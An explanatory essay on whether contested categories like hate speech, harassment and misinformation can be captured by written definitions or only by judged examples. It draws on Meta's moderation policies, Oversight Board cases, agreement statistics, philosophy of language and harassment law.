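# Hate speech, harassment and misinformation: can written rules define them, or only judged examples?

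## The dispute over rules and examples

Online platforms restrict hate speech, harassment and misinformation, and AI developers train models to recognise or avoid them. Roughly, hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group such as a race or a religion, harassment is hostile conduct aimed at a particular person, and misinformation is false or misleading content that passes for true. People who sort real posts disagree about where each category ends, partly because they hold different values, so the categories are contested. Someone who wants another person or a model to sort posts the same way can provide a written definition or a set of already judged examples. Researchers, moderators and lawyers disagree about how much each can achieve.

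The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) recounts a small case from Ecuador that illustrates most of the dispute. In 2025 a Facebook user commented on a photo of a singer's band and twice called another user "my cholo". The word is an old insult for indigenous and mestizo people of low social standing, though some of the people it refers to now use it with pride. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the comment. The user appealed to the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and called the word "a simple greeting of affection for a friend". Meta restored the comment after the Board raised the case.

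Meta's written rule does seem to cover the comment. Its public *Hateful Conduct* policy bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" against people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or caste. The commenter described a person with such a word. Meta makes an exception for slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear, but the commenter used the word to greet a friend, which is not obviously empowering. Meta's eventual reason was that Ecuadorians often use the word endearingly, which put the comment in a "positive context". That phrase does not appear in the published exception.

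The Oversight Board treats the removal as bad enforcement of a sound exception. That reading fits two other posts in the same decision, from Greece and Germany, whose speakers applied a slur to themselves, but it fits the Ecuadorian comment less well. A reviewer who knew the policy by heart but knew nothing of Ecuadorian usage would have had little chance of judging the comment correctly without either a longer rule or a few similar earlier comments with their verdicts.

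### What a rule promises and what an example offers

A definitional rule is a written statement of the conditions under which something belongs to a category. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* sets out the strict form, in which the conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, meaning that every member meets each condition and anything that meets them all is a member. For example, a grandmother is a woman who has a child who has a child. Dropping any part of this definition would let in people who are not grandmothers, and no further condition is needed. The main attraction of a definition is that it works for people who do not already know the category. Someone who had never heard the word "grandmother" could use this one to pick out the grandmothers in a village from family records.

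Meta defines slurs as words that create an atmosphere of exclusion, but a stranger to Ecuador cannot tell from that definition which words do so there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* points out that definitions based on the words a speaker uses also tend to cover both too little and too much. They leave out "Arabs out of France", which contains no slur, and include slurs that members of the target group have reclaimed.

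A judged example is a concrete case together with the verdict someone gave on it, such as the "my cholo" comment with the label "allowed". Someone can pass it on without knowing why the verdict is right. The example also includes details that someone writing rules might never think to list, such as the possessive "my" or the setting under a band photo. But it doesn't show which of those details mattered. A learner could conclude that the word is harmless in Ecuador, between friends, or after "my", and these conclusions lead to different verdicts on the next comment. More examples narrow the choice if someone picks them well.

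A precedent is a judged example that later decision-makers have a duty to follow. In law, that duty holds even when they disagree with the precedent. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models, cites an old dictionary definition under which a precedent serves as "an example or rule for subsequent cases". The definition leaves open whether a precedent is an example or a rule. Lawyers distinguish the rule that a case lays down from the facts that illustrate it, but Caputo argues that the line between them is hard to draw. The Oversight Board gives no precedential value to summary decisions, so its Ecuadorian verdict is a judged example but not a precedent.

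### What "socially constructed" means

People who favour examples often describe these categories as socially constructed, meaning that things belong to them because of how a community treats and judges those things. A banknote, for example, is money because people accept it as money. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) describes toxicity, misinformation and hate speech as socially constructed.

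A socially constructed category can be real and precisely defined. Mason's *Social metaphysics* (2018) explains that constructionists about race hold that races exist and are social in nature. A legislature invented the category of licensed driver, and a police officer can check in a minute whether somebody belongs to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* distinguishes what sets a category up from what its conditions of membership are, two questions that are easily confused. To conclude that a socially constructed category is impossible to define, one must also assume that the community's verdicts follow no condition that anyone could write down.

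*Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (Khalidi, 2015) sorts constructed categories by how closely they depend on people's attitudes. A recession can happen in a country where nobody has the idea of a recession. Money depends on people having attitudes towards money in general, but a coin at the bottom of a well is still money when nobody is thinking about it. Other categories require an attitude towards each member. For example, a person holds an office only because people take that person to hold it.

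Where hate speech falls on this scale makes a practical difference. Meta calls slurs words that "inherently" exclude, so each use counts as exclusionary unless an exception applies. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2026) takes a different approach to toxic speech, its umbrella term for hateful, abusive and offensive language. Under its definition, an utterance is toxic only when an audience perceives it as breaking a norm and feels stress as a result. An obscene insult in Chinese therefore scores low if it is sent to somebody who reads no Chinese. This is a short written definition, but nobody can apply it to the text of a post alone, which is often all that a moderator has.

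### From a written policy to a model

A policy is the full set of written rules that a platform or developer uses to decide what to allow. There are several steps between a policy and a decision on any one post, and Meta has published enough about its practice for an outsider to follow most of them.

Meta's policy is mainly rules, with examples mixed in. It bans comparisons of people to insects, "including but not limited to" cockroaches. Similar wording recurs throughout the policy, so readers have to judge what else is similar enough to belong on each list. The next layer, labelling instructions, includes lists of slurs. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, local teams maintain these lists for their markets, with guidance on permissible uses such as clear self-reference or a harmless second meaning. Each entry records a judgment about a word rather than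 a post.

The instructions go to annotators, who label texts with terms such as "hateful" or "not hateful". At Meta, the reviewers who decide on posts also do this work, using software that highlights slurs by region and displays definitions of certain words. When they find a violation, they mark which policy the post breaks, and the company uses those labels to improve its detection algorithms, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) describes. At this stage, the labeled posts are passed on without the written rule.

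One way to use the pile of judged examples is to train a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories. This is often done by fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model's internal parameters through further training on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says a conventional classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from what the posts labelled unsafe have in common. It may also pick up a hidden definition, an unwritten criterion that shapes verdicts. For example, if the people who built the training set found hateful posts by searching for slurs, the classifier may learn to react to the slurs. The labels can also reflect outdated rules. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-as-Prompt* that companies revise their guidelines but often find it impractical to relabel existing examples.

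The newer way is to put the policy in the prompt, the text that a language model receives when it is used. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this policy-as-prompt. The prompt can contain the policy alone or add sample posts that do and do not violate it, and a moderator can change the rule by editing a sentence. Chance and Chang (2026) report in *Policy Over Purpose* that platforms are moving in this direction as Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments, goes out of service. But Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) stress in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the model's developer has usually given it instructions that take priority over a moderator's.

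Even systems that read a written policy rely on judged examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads whatever policy a developer supplies, but the company trained the model's internal forerunner by rewarding it for matching the verdicts of human experts. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still outperform the released model. To test whether a prompt conveys the policy, developers generally compare the model's answers with labels they treat as correct. Before Meta lets a new system enforce anything, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Since nearly every stage involves both rules and examples, much depends on which takes precedence when they conflict.

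### Measuring agreement

If a definition does what it promises, two people who read it should label the same posts the same way. Counting how often they agree is a poor test, because most posts are harmless and two careless annotators will agree about those. Researchers therefore use an agreement coefficient, a number that measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. For two annotators the usual one is Cohen's kappa:

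kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 comments and each flags 10 as hateful, but only 5 of the flagged comments are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 0.90 even though they share only half of their flags. If each had flagged a tenth of the comments at random, both would flag a given comment with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

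A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Kappa can also measure how well a model's labels match reference labels, where accuracy alone can overstate how well the model does. In the test set that Chance and Chang used, about 59 percent of the posts are reclaimed uses of a slur, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59 percent of the time but have a kappa of zero.

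Kappa depends on how common the category is. If the two annotators had each flagged 50 comments, 45 of them the same, they would again have agreed on 90 out of 100, but chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. A low kappa for a rare category is therefore weaker evidence of confusion than it looks. A high kappa indicates that the annotators are applying much the same criterion, but it may not be the one in the written instructions.

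Krippendorff's alpha is the common choice for larger groups of annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is read on much the same scale as kappa, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which are common. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who had trouble labelling a post about a slur because the word in it referred to an actual dog. The paper treats an alpha of 0.80 as high.

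### Three claims that need separate evidence

The mildest claim in the dispute is that definitions leave gaps, so two careful readers of the same rule will sometimes reach different verdicts. Hardly anyone denies this. Chance and Chang call policies in natural language inherently underspecified, and Palla and colleagues describe platforms regularly updating their guidelines as new edge cases appear. Gaps alone are a weak objection to written rules, since an author who finds one can add a sentence to fill it. But each addition makes the rules longer, and past some point annotators stop reading them.

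A stronger claim is that examples convey the category better than definitions do. Researchers can test this by giving one group the guidelines and another group past decisions, as Chen and Zhang did with both people and language models. The result depends on how "better" is measured. If it means closer to the reference labels, then the measure is itself a set of judged examples, and a method that shows earlier verdicts from the same community may start with an advantage. A user who wants to know why a comment was removed may care more about a reason that can be read and challenged.

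The strongest claim is that only examples can convey a category such as hate speech. Experiments in which examples work better than definitions cannot prove this, however many there are, because someone might still write a better definition. A single definition that worked for people unfamiliar with the category would disprove it. In the 2025 version of their work, Chen and Zhang come close to the claim when they write that formalising the criteria accurately can be "difficult (or even impossible)", but they recommend using past decisions to complement written rules, not to replace them.

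Critics of the strongest claim, that only examples can convey what hate speech is, reply that a set of judged examples also contains a definition. It is the pattern that makes the verdicts consistent, and someone could try to write it down. Meta's explanation of the Ecuadorian case already contains a loose rule of this kind. The company concluded from how people in Ecuador often use the word that this use was positive, and positive uses are permissible. Anyone defending the strongest claim has to show that every such written rule will fall short, however many sentences people add to it.

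## Philosophical reasons why these categories resist definition

Philosophers have offered several reasons why a written definition of a term like "hate speech" might always be inadequate. The things the term covers may have no feature in common. People who use the term may disagree about the values behind it, or they may meet cases that no rule-writer imagined. The cases may also seem alike only from a particular moral outlook. People often confuse these reasons, but each leads to different advice for someone drafting a rule.

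### Family resemblance

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argues that things with the same name need not share a common feature. He asks readers to look at games and see whether anything is common to all of them. Players compete in chess but not in patience, which has only one player. Ball games usually have winners, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but lacks most other features of games. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities among games, like the build, facial features and eye colour that recur among members of a family.

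Games are an imperfect example of a category whose members share no common feature. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. This definition fits chess and golf well, but not ring-a-ring-a-roses. Failing to find a common feature doesn't prove that there is none, so each category said to lack one needs its own investigation.

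In the two-part article *What Is Hate Speech?*, the political theorist Alexander Brown (2017) begins with the definition that the term suggests. On this definition, hate speech is speech or other expressive conduct that concerns people with a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, and is closely connected with hatred. Brown argues that the required connection with hatred is a myth.

Hate speech is hard to define by its connection with hatred. A politician who argues for racial equality in a racist society may provoke widespread hatred without engaging in hate speech, so hearers' reactions are not a reliable test. Speakers may also express something other than hatred. Brown imagines an evangelical Christian who tells people entering an LGBT club that they will go to hell unless they repent. The speaker may feel religious conviction or disgust and no hatred. Other speakers feel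 contempt and regard their targets as beneath the attention that hatred requires. Motives and intended effects also vary, since some people use slurs to fit in with friends or to shock.

Brown tests a definition here against judged examples, and most of the judgments rest on his own sense of how people use the term, not on a survey. He admits that some of his cases divide opinion, such as a scientist who publishes claims about race and IQ. Still, his argument about hatred improves the definition more than it undermines the idea of having one. A moderator can rarely tell what a stranger feels, so a rule that doesn't mention hatred is also easier to apply.

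The condition about protected characteristics is harder to repair. Writers usually give examples, such as race, religion and disability, rather than a complete list. If "protected" means protected by current law, nobody can sensibly complain that the law ignores hate speech against some other group. If it means that the law ought to protect the characteristic, the definition depends on a theory of what hate speech law is for.

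One response is to define hate speech with a list. "Jade" means nephrite or jadeite, and "hate speech" could likewise mean speech that insults, degrades, defames, stereotypes or incites hatred against people because of their race, religion, sexual orientation and so on. The second part of Brown's *What Is Hate Speech?* (2017) raises two main objections. The first is that such a list doesn't identify any single quality that the items share, which is also Wittgenstein's complaint about defining games this way. That matters to a philosopher looking for an essence, but a moderator could work very well from a complete list. The second objection, that nobody can complete the list in advance, is more damaging in practice. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda, who helped to introduce the term "hate speech" in the late 1980s, used it mainly for racist insults. People have been finding new uses for it ever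 since, and Brown sees no sign that they will stop.

Brown concludes that "hate speech" has a family of related meanings, which reflect the different purposes people use the term for. Matsuda and other critical race theorists wanted to draw attention to the harm everyday racism does to its victims, so they took slurs and face-to-face abuse as the central cases. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron is concerned with whether people can feel they are members of society in good standing, so he thinks of hate speech as group libel. Other scholars worry about threats to democracy and concentrate on incitement.

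If this is right, no single definition will match every use of the term, but Brown concludes that separate definitions of incitement to hatred, group defamation and discriminatory harassment could each work well. He thinks people are much more likely to agree on narrow definitions of particular members of the family, and that criminal offences need such definitions because a court has to check each element against the facts. A platform that followed this approach would replace one broad rule with several specific ones.

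Wittgenstein gives examples a higher standing than they usually have. Someone who explains games by describing a few and adding "this and similar things" is not, in his view, hinting at a common feature that they cannot put into words. The learner has to use the examples in a certain way, but the same is true of a definition, which people can also misunderstand. This shows that examples can be a complete explanation, but not that they are the only possible one.

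### Essential contestability

A dispute can also continue because the people involved want different things. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, starts from the sentence "This picture is painted in oils". Someone may object that the painter used tempera, but both sides agree on what it means to paint in oils. When people argue over whether the picture is a work of art, they often disagree about what should count as art. Gallie thought some concepts, including art and democracy, produce genuine disputes of this kind that never end. He gave seven conditions for such a concept, and hate speech meets some of them better than others.

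| Gallie's condition | How hate speech compares |
|---|---|
| The concept credits something with value | It condemns |
| The thing it evaluates is complex | Words, ideas, targets and harms all matter |
| People can rank the parts differently | Some put harm first, others dignity |
| Changing circumstances can modify it | Its users have extended it far beyond racist insults |
| Users know that others contest their use | Opponents accuse each other of hate speech |
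| All users accept the authority of an original example | Some critics reject the concept altogether |
| Competition plausibly helps to develop what the original example achieved | In Hungary it wore the term out |

These categories resist definition mainly because people rank the concerns behind them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the legal scholar Robert Post, who says that a definition of hate speech can start from the harm it causes, the words it uses, the ideas it conveys or its connection to dignity. Someone who cares most about dignity may want to ban a calmly worded poster that tells Muslims to leave, while someone who cares most about immediate psychological injury may worry more about abuse shouted in the street. Each can understand the other's definition and still reject it.

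People also have a reason to keep contesting what counts as hate speech, because the label condemns whatever it is applied to, and whoever gets it accepted gains an advantage. Brown mentions two Kenyan politicians charged with inciting hatred, each of whom claimed to be innocent and accused the other. Others attack the label itself. In 1996, for example, a Hungarian historian compared it to "enemy of the people".

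One such contest, over the Hungarian word for hate speech, is unusually well documented. Boromisza-Habashi's *Speaking Hatefully*, which draws partly on fieldwork in Budapest between 2004 and 2007, traces the word's competing meanings and treats the arguments over it as part of a larger political and moral struggle. Boromisza-Habashi's later chapter in *Digital Hate* reports that the contest made the term less useful against racism, and that the debates became so predictable that all but a few politicians stopped using it. This fits Gallie's picture of a dispute that no argument can settle, but not his hope that rival users would develop a concept by competing over it.

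The encyclopedia treats Brown's conclusion as a case of essential contestability, but Brown says explicitly that he is not describing a disagreement over the correct definition. If "hate speech" has several meanings, two people who argue about a post may be using the term in different senses, and they can clear up the confusion by saying which meaning each has in mind. If the concept is essentially contested, explaining what each of them means clarifies the disagreement but does not resolve it.

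If Gallie's account fits, better wording will not end the dispute over where hate speech begins. Judged examples will not end it either, because someone who objects to the values behind a rule will also object to the verdicts that follow from them. An authority can still choose one side's definition and have reviewers apply it consistently. The reviewers would then agree about what the rule covers, even though they still disagreed about whether it is the right rule.

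Gallie's label is also easy to misuse. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a study of the idea and its reception, finds Gallie's thesis obscure enough to have produced conflicting interpretations. Karklina (2022), who writes about human dignity in law, notes that calling a concept essentially contested is tempting because it relieves people of the pressure to define it. A drafter who blames the concept for a poor rule may just have drafted it badly.

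### Open texture

Even people who agree on their values and mean the same thing by a word can meet a case that none of them thought about. Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in his paper *Verifiability* (1945). He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. Our usual ways of recognising cats don't settle whether it is one, because nobody had a reason to consider the question. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, since a further rule can make a vague word such as "pink" more precise, but no set of rules will anticipate everything that might happen.

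H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into legal philosophy. His best-known example, developed in *The Concept of Law* (1961), is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. They banned vehicles to keep the park peaceful but never considered how much peace they would give up to let children play with toy cars, so someone has to make that choice when the case arises.

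In a similar example from Wittgenstein, one person asks another to teach the children a game, and the other teaches them to gamble with dice. The first person can fairly object that they didn't mean that sort of game, even though they hadn't thought of gambling when they asked.

*Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* opens with a series of hard cases, some of which a rule's drafter may not have foreseen. For example, is it hate speech to use a slur for gay men against a straight man, and if so, who is the victim? The drafter of a rule against attacking people for their sexual orientation may well have assumed that the target would have that orientation, and can fix the gap by adding a few words about perceived characteristics. Other cases on the list are familiar controversies. People have argued for decades about whether it is hate speech when a Black person calls a white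 person a "white devil", so a drafter who leaves that question open is avoiding a known dispute.

Hart thought that rules settle most ordinary cases and leave a margin for judgment. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that the words alone settle even the ordinary cases. He asked whether the park rule would forbid local people from mounting a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but we can't decide whether the rule applies without asking what the rule is for. Similarly, Meta allowed the Ecuadorian Facebook comment although it fell within the wording of the ban.

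Of these arguments, open texture does the least to undermine written rules. It implies that a drafter can fix each gap after finding it, but can never be sure that no gaps remain. How much this matters depends on how fast new cases arrive. A park authority may need to revise its rule once a decade, but moderators face people who want to get hateful messages past them and so have a strong incentive to invent cases the rules don't cover.

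Hart pointed out that examples have open texture too. He described a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, how quickly he does it, or where he puts the hat. Hart thought a general rule usually gives clearer guidance than such an example, but that both leave some cases undecided.

### Evaluation without a descriptive outline

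John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) makes a more radical argument about words such as "cruel" and "brave", which both describe and evaluate. An outsider could study everything that a community has called cruel and describe each act in neutral terms, such as who did what and how much it hurt. McDowell argues that we have no reason to assume that these descriptions will form a recognisable group. The acts may belong together only because of what the community finds objectionable in them. An outsider who cannot see why the community objects would then be unable to predict what it will call cruel next. In McDowell's view, the outsider must be able to enter imaginatively into the community's outlook, but need not adopt it.

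"Hate speech" can plausibly be treated this way. Brown observes that people talk of an epidemic of hate speech but never of an epidemic of apple pie, because the term "hate speech" already implies that something is bad. Critics of hate speech laws who write "so-called hate speech" acknowledge this implication and try to avoid it.

Definitions of hate speech tend to run into the difficulty one would expect from McDowell's argument. Those that avoid evaluative language, for example by listing forbidden words, also cover affectionate and reclaimed uses. Those that fit the cases better use words such as "vilify" or "degrade", which readers can apply only if they already have some idea of what is degrading. If grouping the cases requires a point of view, someone has to decide whose point of view to use. Post appeals to a society's norms to separate outrageous speech from respectful controversy.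 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a minority with little influence over those norms would also have little influence over what counts as hate speech against it.

This problem also affects misinformation. Falsity is not a value judgment, but many misleading statements are hard to call false. Brown discusses a British newspaper column from 1995 that attributed stonings, acid attacks and other atrocities to "Muslims everywhere". The claim is false if it means all Muslims, but the columnist could reply that he only meant that some Muslims do these things, that these acts are more common among Muslims than among others, or that they are worth noticing. A fact-checker who calls the column misleading has to judge what readers will take from it and which omissions matter. Reviewers of harassment must also use judgment to distinguish hostile persistence from legitimate criticism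 of, say, a politician.

If McDowell is right about these categories, a rule can work well among people who share an outlook and fail for everyone else. The definition of a grandmother doesn't depend on a shared outlook in this way. Replacing a rule's evaluative words with neutral ones would often make it worse, even if reviewers then applied it more consistently. Examples might help a newcomer understand the outlook, but a newcomer who missed their point would be no better at judging the next case.

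McDowell's argument shows only that an evaluative category might have no descriptive outline. Hate speech may still have one, since many cases share descriptive features, such as a reference to a group.

### Choosing a definition for a purpose

Many people need a definition of hate speech only for a particular task. A legislator wants to specify an offence, and a researcher wants to count something. They can stipulate what the term will mean for that task without capturing everything it means. Wittgenstein accepts this in the same passages where he denies that all games share a feature. He writes that we can draw a boundary for a special purpose, just as we can stipulate that one pace is 75 centimetres. A blurred boundary is a problem only when somebody has to decide a case near it. People could measure in paces before anyone fixed the length, and they can act on the vague instruction "Stand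 roughly there".

The philosopher Sally Haslanger argues in *Gender and Race* (2000) that besides asking what people mean by a word, we can ask what we need the concept for and define it accordingly. Her definition of "woman" refers to social subordination because she wanted a concept that would help feminists identify and fight injustice. Post applies similar reasoning to hate speech when he says that any definition must be justified by its results. Critics can then ask whether a definition covers too much or too little for its purpose, without first agreeing on what hate speech really is.

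Courts show that the approach can work. As Brown describes, the European Court of Human Rights has used a definition that the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted in 1997. It covers expression that spreads, incites, promotes or justifies racial hatred and other hatred based on intolerance. The Court added that words must be capable of inciting hatred or violence, not just of offending or shocking. In 2015, another Council of Europe body, which advises governments on racism, chose a much wider definition that includes insults and negative stereotypes. Both definitions can be right, because the wider one suits that body's recommendations, which go beyond prosecution to education and support for victims.

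Stipulation has drawbacks. The Committee of Ministers' phrase about other hatred based on intolerance leaves judges to decide what else belongs, so the definition still has open texture and judges still have to make evaluations. The dispute over values also becomes a dispute over which purpose to choose. Brown warns that an authoritarian government could find it useful to define hate speech in a way that silences its critics. But legislators can debate purposes in public and settle the dispute by a vote, at least for a time.

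The most serious objection is that a stipulated definition changes the subject. To test this, suppose a platform kept every condition in its hate speech rule but called the banned material "category 7 content". Reviewers could apply the rule exactly as before, and users could still learn what would get a post removed. Stipulation therefore solves the problem of applying the rule and explaining it to users.

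A stipulated definition can fail people who rely on the ordinary meaning of "hate speech". If a user complains that the platform tolerates hate speech against her, a moderator does not answer her by saying that the posts are not in category 7. A researcher who defines hate speech as incitement and then reports that it has halved will mislead readers if slurs and insults have become more common. To find out how closely a stipulated definition matches the ordinary meaning, someone has to collect people's verdicts on particular posts and compare them with the rule's results.

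## What happens when hate speech, harassment and misinformation are defined in writing

Legislators, courts and platforms set definitions because they have cases to decide. Their definitions settle many questions, but most contain a word or two that readers can apply only by making the kind of judgment the definition was meant to replace. In harassment law that word is "severe", and in misinformation rules it is usually "misleading". In hate speech rules the word varies more.

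### Hate speech

The working definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of who they are. It lists religion, ethnicity, gender and several other characteristics, ending with "other identity factor". Readers therefore have to decide what is pejorative and which identities count. For example, they have to decide whether the definition covers a pejorative remark about someone's football club, which some fans would say is part of who they are. The UN says this is not a legal definition and that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech.

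A criminal statute needs a narrower definition. The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026), in force since July 2026, defines hatred as "an emotion of an intense and extreme nature" and ties it to vilifying and detesting others. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026), the definition reflects Supreme Court decisions that courts across the country already apply. The wording comes from one of those precedents, the Court's 1990 decision in the case of James Keegstra, a schoolteacher who taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories.

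In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca (2025), a member of parliament read out an earlier draft that described hatred as "stronger than disdain or dislike". The member doubted that this would help. The final version replaced the comparison with adjectives, but a judge still has to decide how strong the feeling must be. Another clause may help more. Under it, a statement does not promote hatred "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends", which rules out a prosecution based on offence alone.

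The Canadian act also takes the opposite approach and lists specific symbols. It makes it an offence to wilfully promote hatred by publicly displaying certain symbols, including the swastika, the SS bolts and a noose. Applying the list still takes judgement, because the act also covers symbols that closely resemble the listed ones. It also allows a defence of "a legitimate purpose", such as journalism, education or art, so police have to work out why someone is displaying a symbol even when they recognise it immediately.

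Meta's policy depends less on emotion. It bans "direct attacks against people", as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of protected characteristics. The difficult word is "attack", which Facebook did not define until August 2018, when it listed violent or dehumanising speech, statements of inferiority, and calls for exclusion or segregation, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023). The distinction between people and concepts also requires judgment. Meta removes attacks on a religion's followers but allows attacks on the religion itself, unless they are likely to contribute to imminent harm or discrimination against the followers. To decide whether they are, reviewers have to consider circumstances outside the post, such as an approaching election or recent violence.

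### What Meta's rewrite changed

In January 2025 Meta rewrote the policy and renamed it from "hate speech" to "hateful conduct". Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the company's systems had become "increasingly complicated for us to enforce", as The Intercept (2025) reported. Some of the changes shortened the rules. The older text banned users from directing expressions such as "I hate" and "I despise" at a protected group. The current list of banned content includes neither phrase, although the policy's introduction still says that Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust".

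Other changes are hard to notice. The Intercept obtained internal training examples of speech that Meta's new rules allow, including "Immigrants are grubby, filthy pieces of shit". Under the public policy, Meta protects immigrants only against the most severe attacks, which it calls Tier 1. The rewrite removed comparisons with filth and faeces from Tier 1 and put insults about "dirtiness" in Tier 2, which does not protect immigrants. This is probably why the example is allowed, but the change is not marked in the new text, so a reader would have to compare the lists to find it. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now also call ethnic groups "filth", which is difficult to reconcile with the ban on insults about dirtiness.

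Meta's most disputed change was to allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", an exception to its ban on insults about mental illness. Meta justifies the exception by pointing to political and religious discourse about "transgenderism and homosexuality". The Oversight Board objected to the word "transgenderism" and said that Meta's rules must be framed neutrally to be legitimate. Meta declined to commit to a change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. The current text still contains the word. The exception is clear enough that reviewers should have little trouble applying it consistently, even though people dispute the values behind it.

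### How 493 definitions differ

Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, compared definitions on a larger scale. They built a dataset called HateDefCon from 493 definitions in laws, platform policies, dictionaries, Wikipedia and research papers. Three annotators then broke each definition into components, the separate ideas it contains about the target, the speaker's intent and the act. They counted a component as present only if the definition used the component's name or a word derived from it, so "harmful" counted towards "harm" but "hurt" did not.

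The most common components were about targets, especially religion, race, ethnicity and nationality. Sexual orientation was one of the five most common components in dictionaries, research papers and Wikipedia articles, but not in the 116 laws. "Hate" was in the top five only in laws and dictionaries.

Korre and colleagues compared the definition of hate speech used for a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets with the laws of three countries where people speak that dialect. The definition came from an American encyclopedia and includes gender and sexual orientation among the possible targets. Syria's law mentioned only race. Jordan's also covered religion and ethnicity and put more weight on violence and conflict, while Israel's referred to humiliation and persecution. None of the three mentioned gender or sexual orientation, so annotators who followed the dataset's definition would label some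 posts as hate speech that these laws do not address.

HateDefCon is an uneven sample. Platform policies account for 278 of its definitions, but these come from nine companies and are mostly the same texts in different languages, so those companies heavily influence the overall totals. Counting "harm" and "hurt" separately also makes some definitions look more different than they are. Even with this mechanical rule, the annotators' average kappa was only 0.64, mostly because one of them had overlooked a component. Similar oversights probably cause some of the disagreement in any labelling project. The study also tested three definitions on language models, and the most detailed one gave one model its best score and another its worst.

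### Harassment

US courts use a deliberately loose definition of workplace harassment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment but never mentions harassment. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that harassment is illegal if it is "severe or pervasive" enough to change the victim's conditions of employment and create an abusive working environment. Because either is enough, a single assault can qualify, and so can milder remarks that continue for months.

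In *Harris v. Forklift Systems* (1993), Teresa Harris's boss had belittled her in front of colleagues for being a woman and suggested that they go to a hotel to negotiate her raise. The Court said that the victim must perceive the environment as abusive and that a reasonable person would have to find it hostile or abusive. The first condition excludes conduct that did not bother its target, and the second protects employers from claims by unusually sensitive employees. Judges and juries consider how often the conduct happened, how severe it was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with work. No single factor is decisive, and the Court said that the test by its nature could not be mathematically precise. Justice Antonin Scalia complained that this left the decision to "virtually unguided juries", but admitted that he knew of no alternative.

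In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the Court gave the example of a football coach who smacks a player on the buttocks as the player runs onto the field. That does not make the player's workplace abusive, but the coach's secretary could reasonably experience the same act as abusive. A rule that described only the physical act would get one of these cases wrong.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints, gave employers many more examples in its 2024 guidance, which was nearly 200 pages long and included over 75 scenarios, according to Morgan, Brown & Joy's *EEOC Votes to Rescind Enforcement Guidance on Harassment* (2026). The commission voted 2–1 to rescind the guidance on January 22, 2026. The EEOC stressed that the statutes and the Supreme Court's precedents remain in place, so the legal test has not changed,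 but employers no longer have the agency's explanation of how to apply it. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the EEOC received 88,531 new discrimination charges in 2024 and that 40 percent of them, or about 35,000, included allegations of harassment.

A platform cannot hold a hearing for every post, so Meta uses simpler tests. Its bullying and harassment policy, which The Advocate quotes, protects "private adults (who must self-report)" from claims about their sexual orientation or gender identity. Meta uses the report as a sign that the target objects, so if friends tease each other this way, the posts can stay up until one of them complains. The policy also gives public figures less protection than private individuals.

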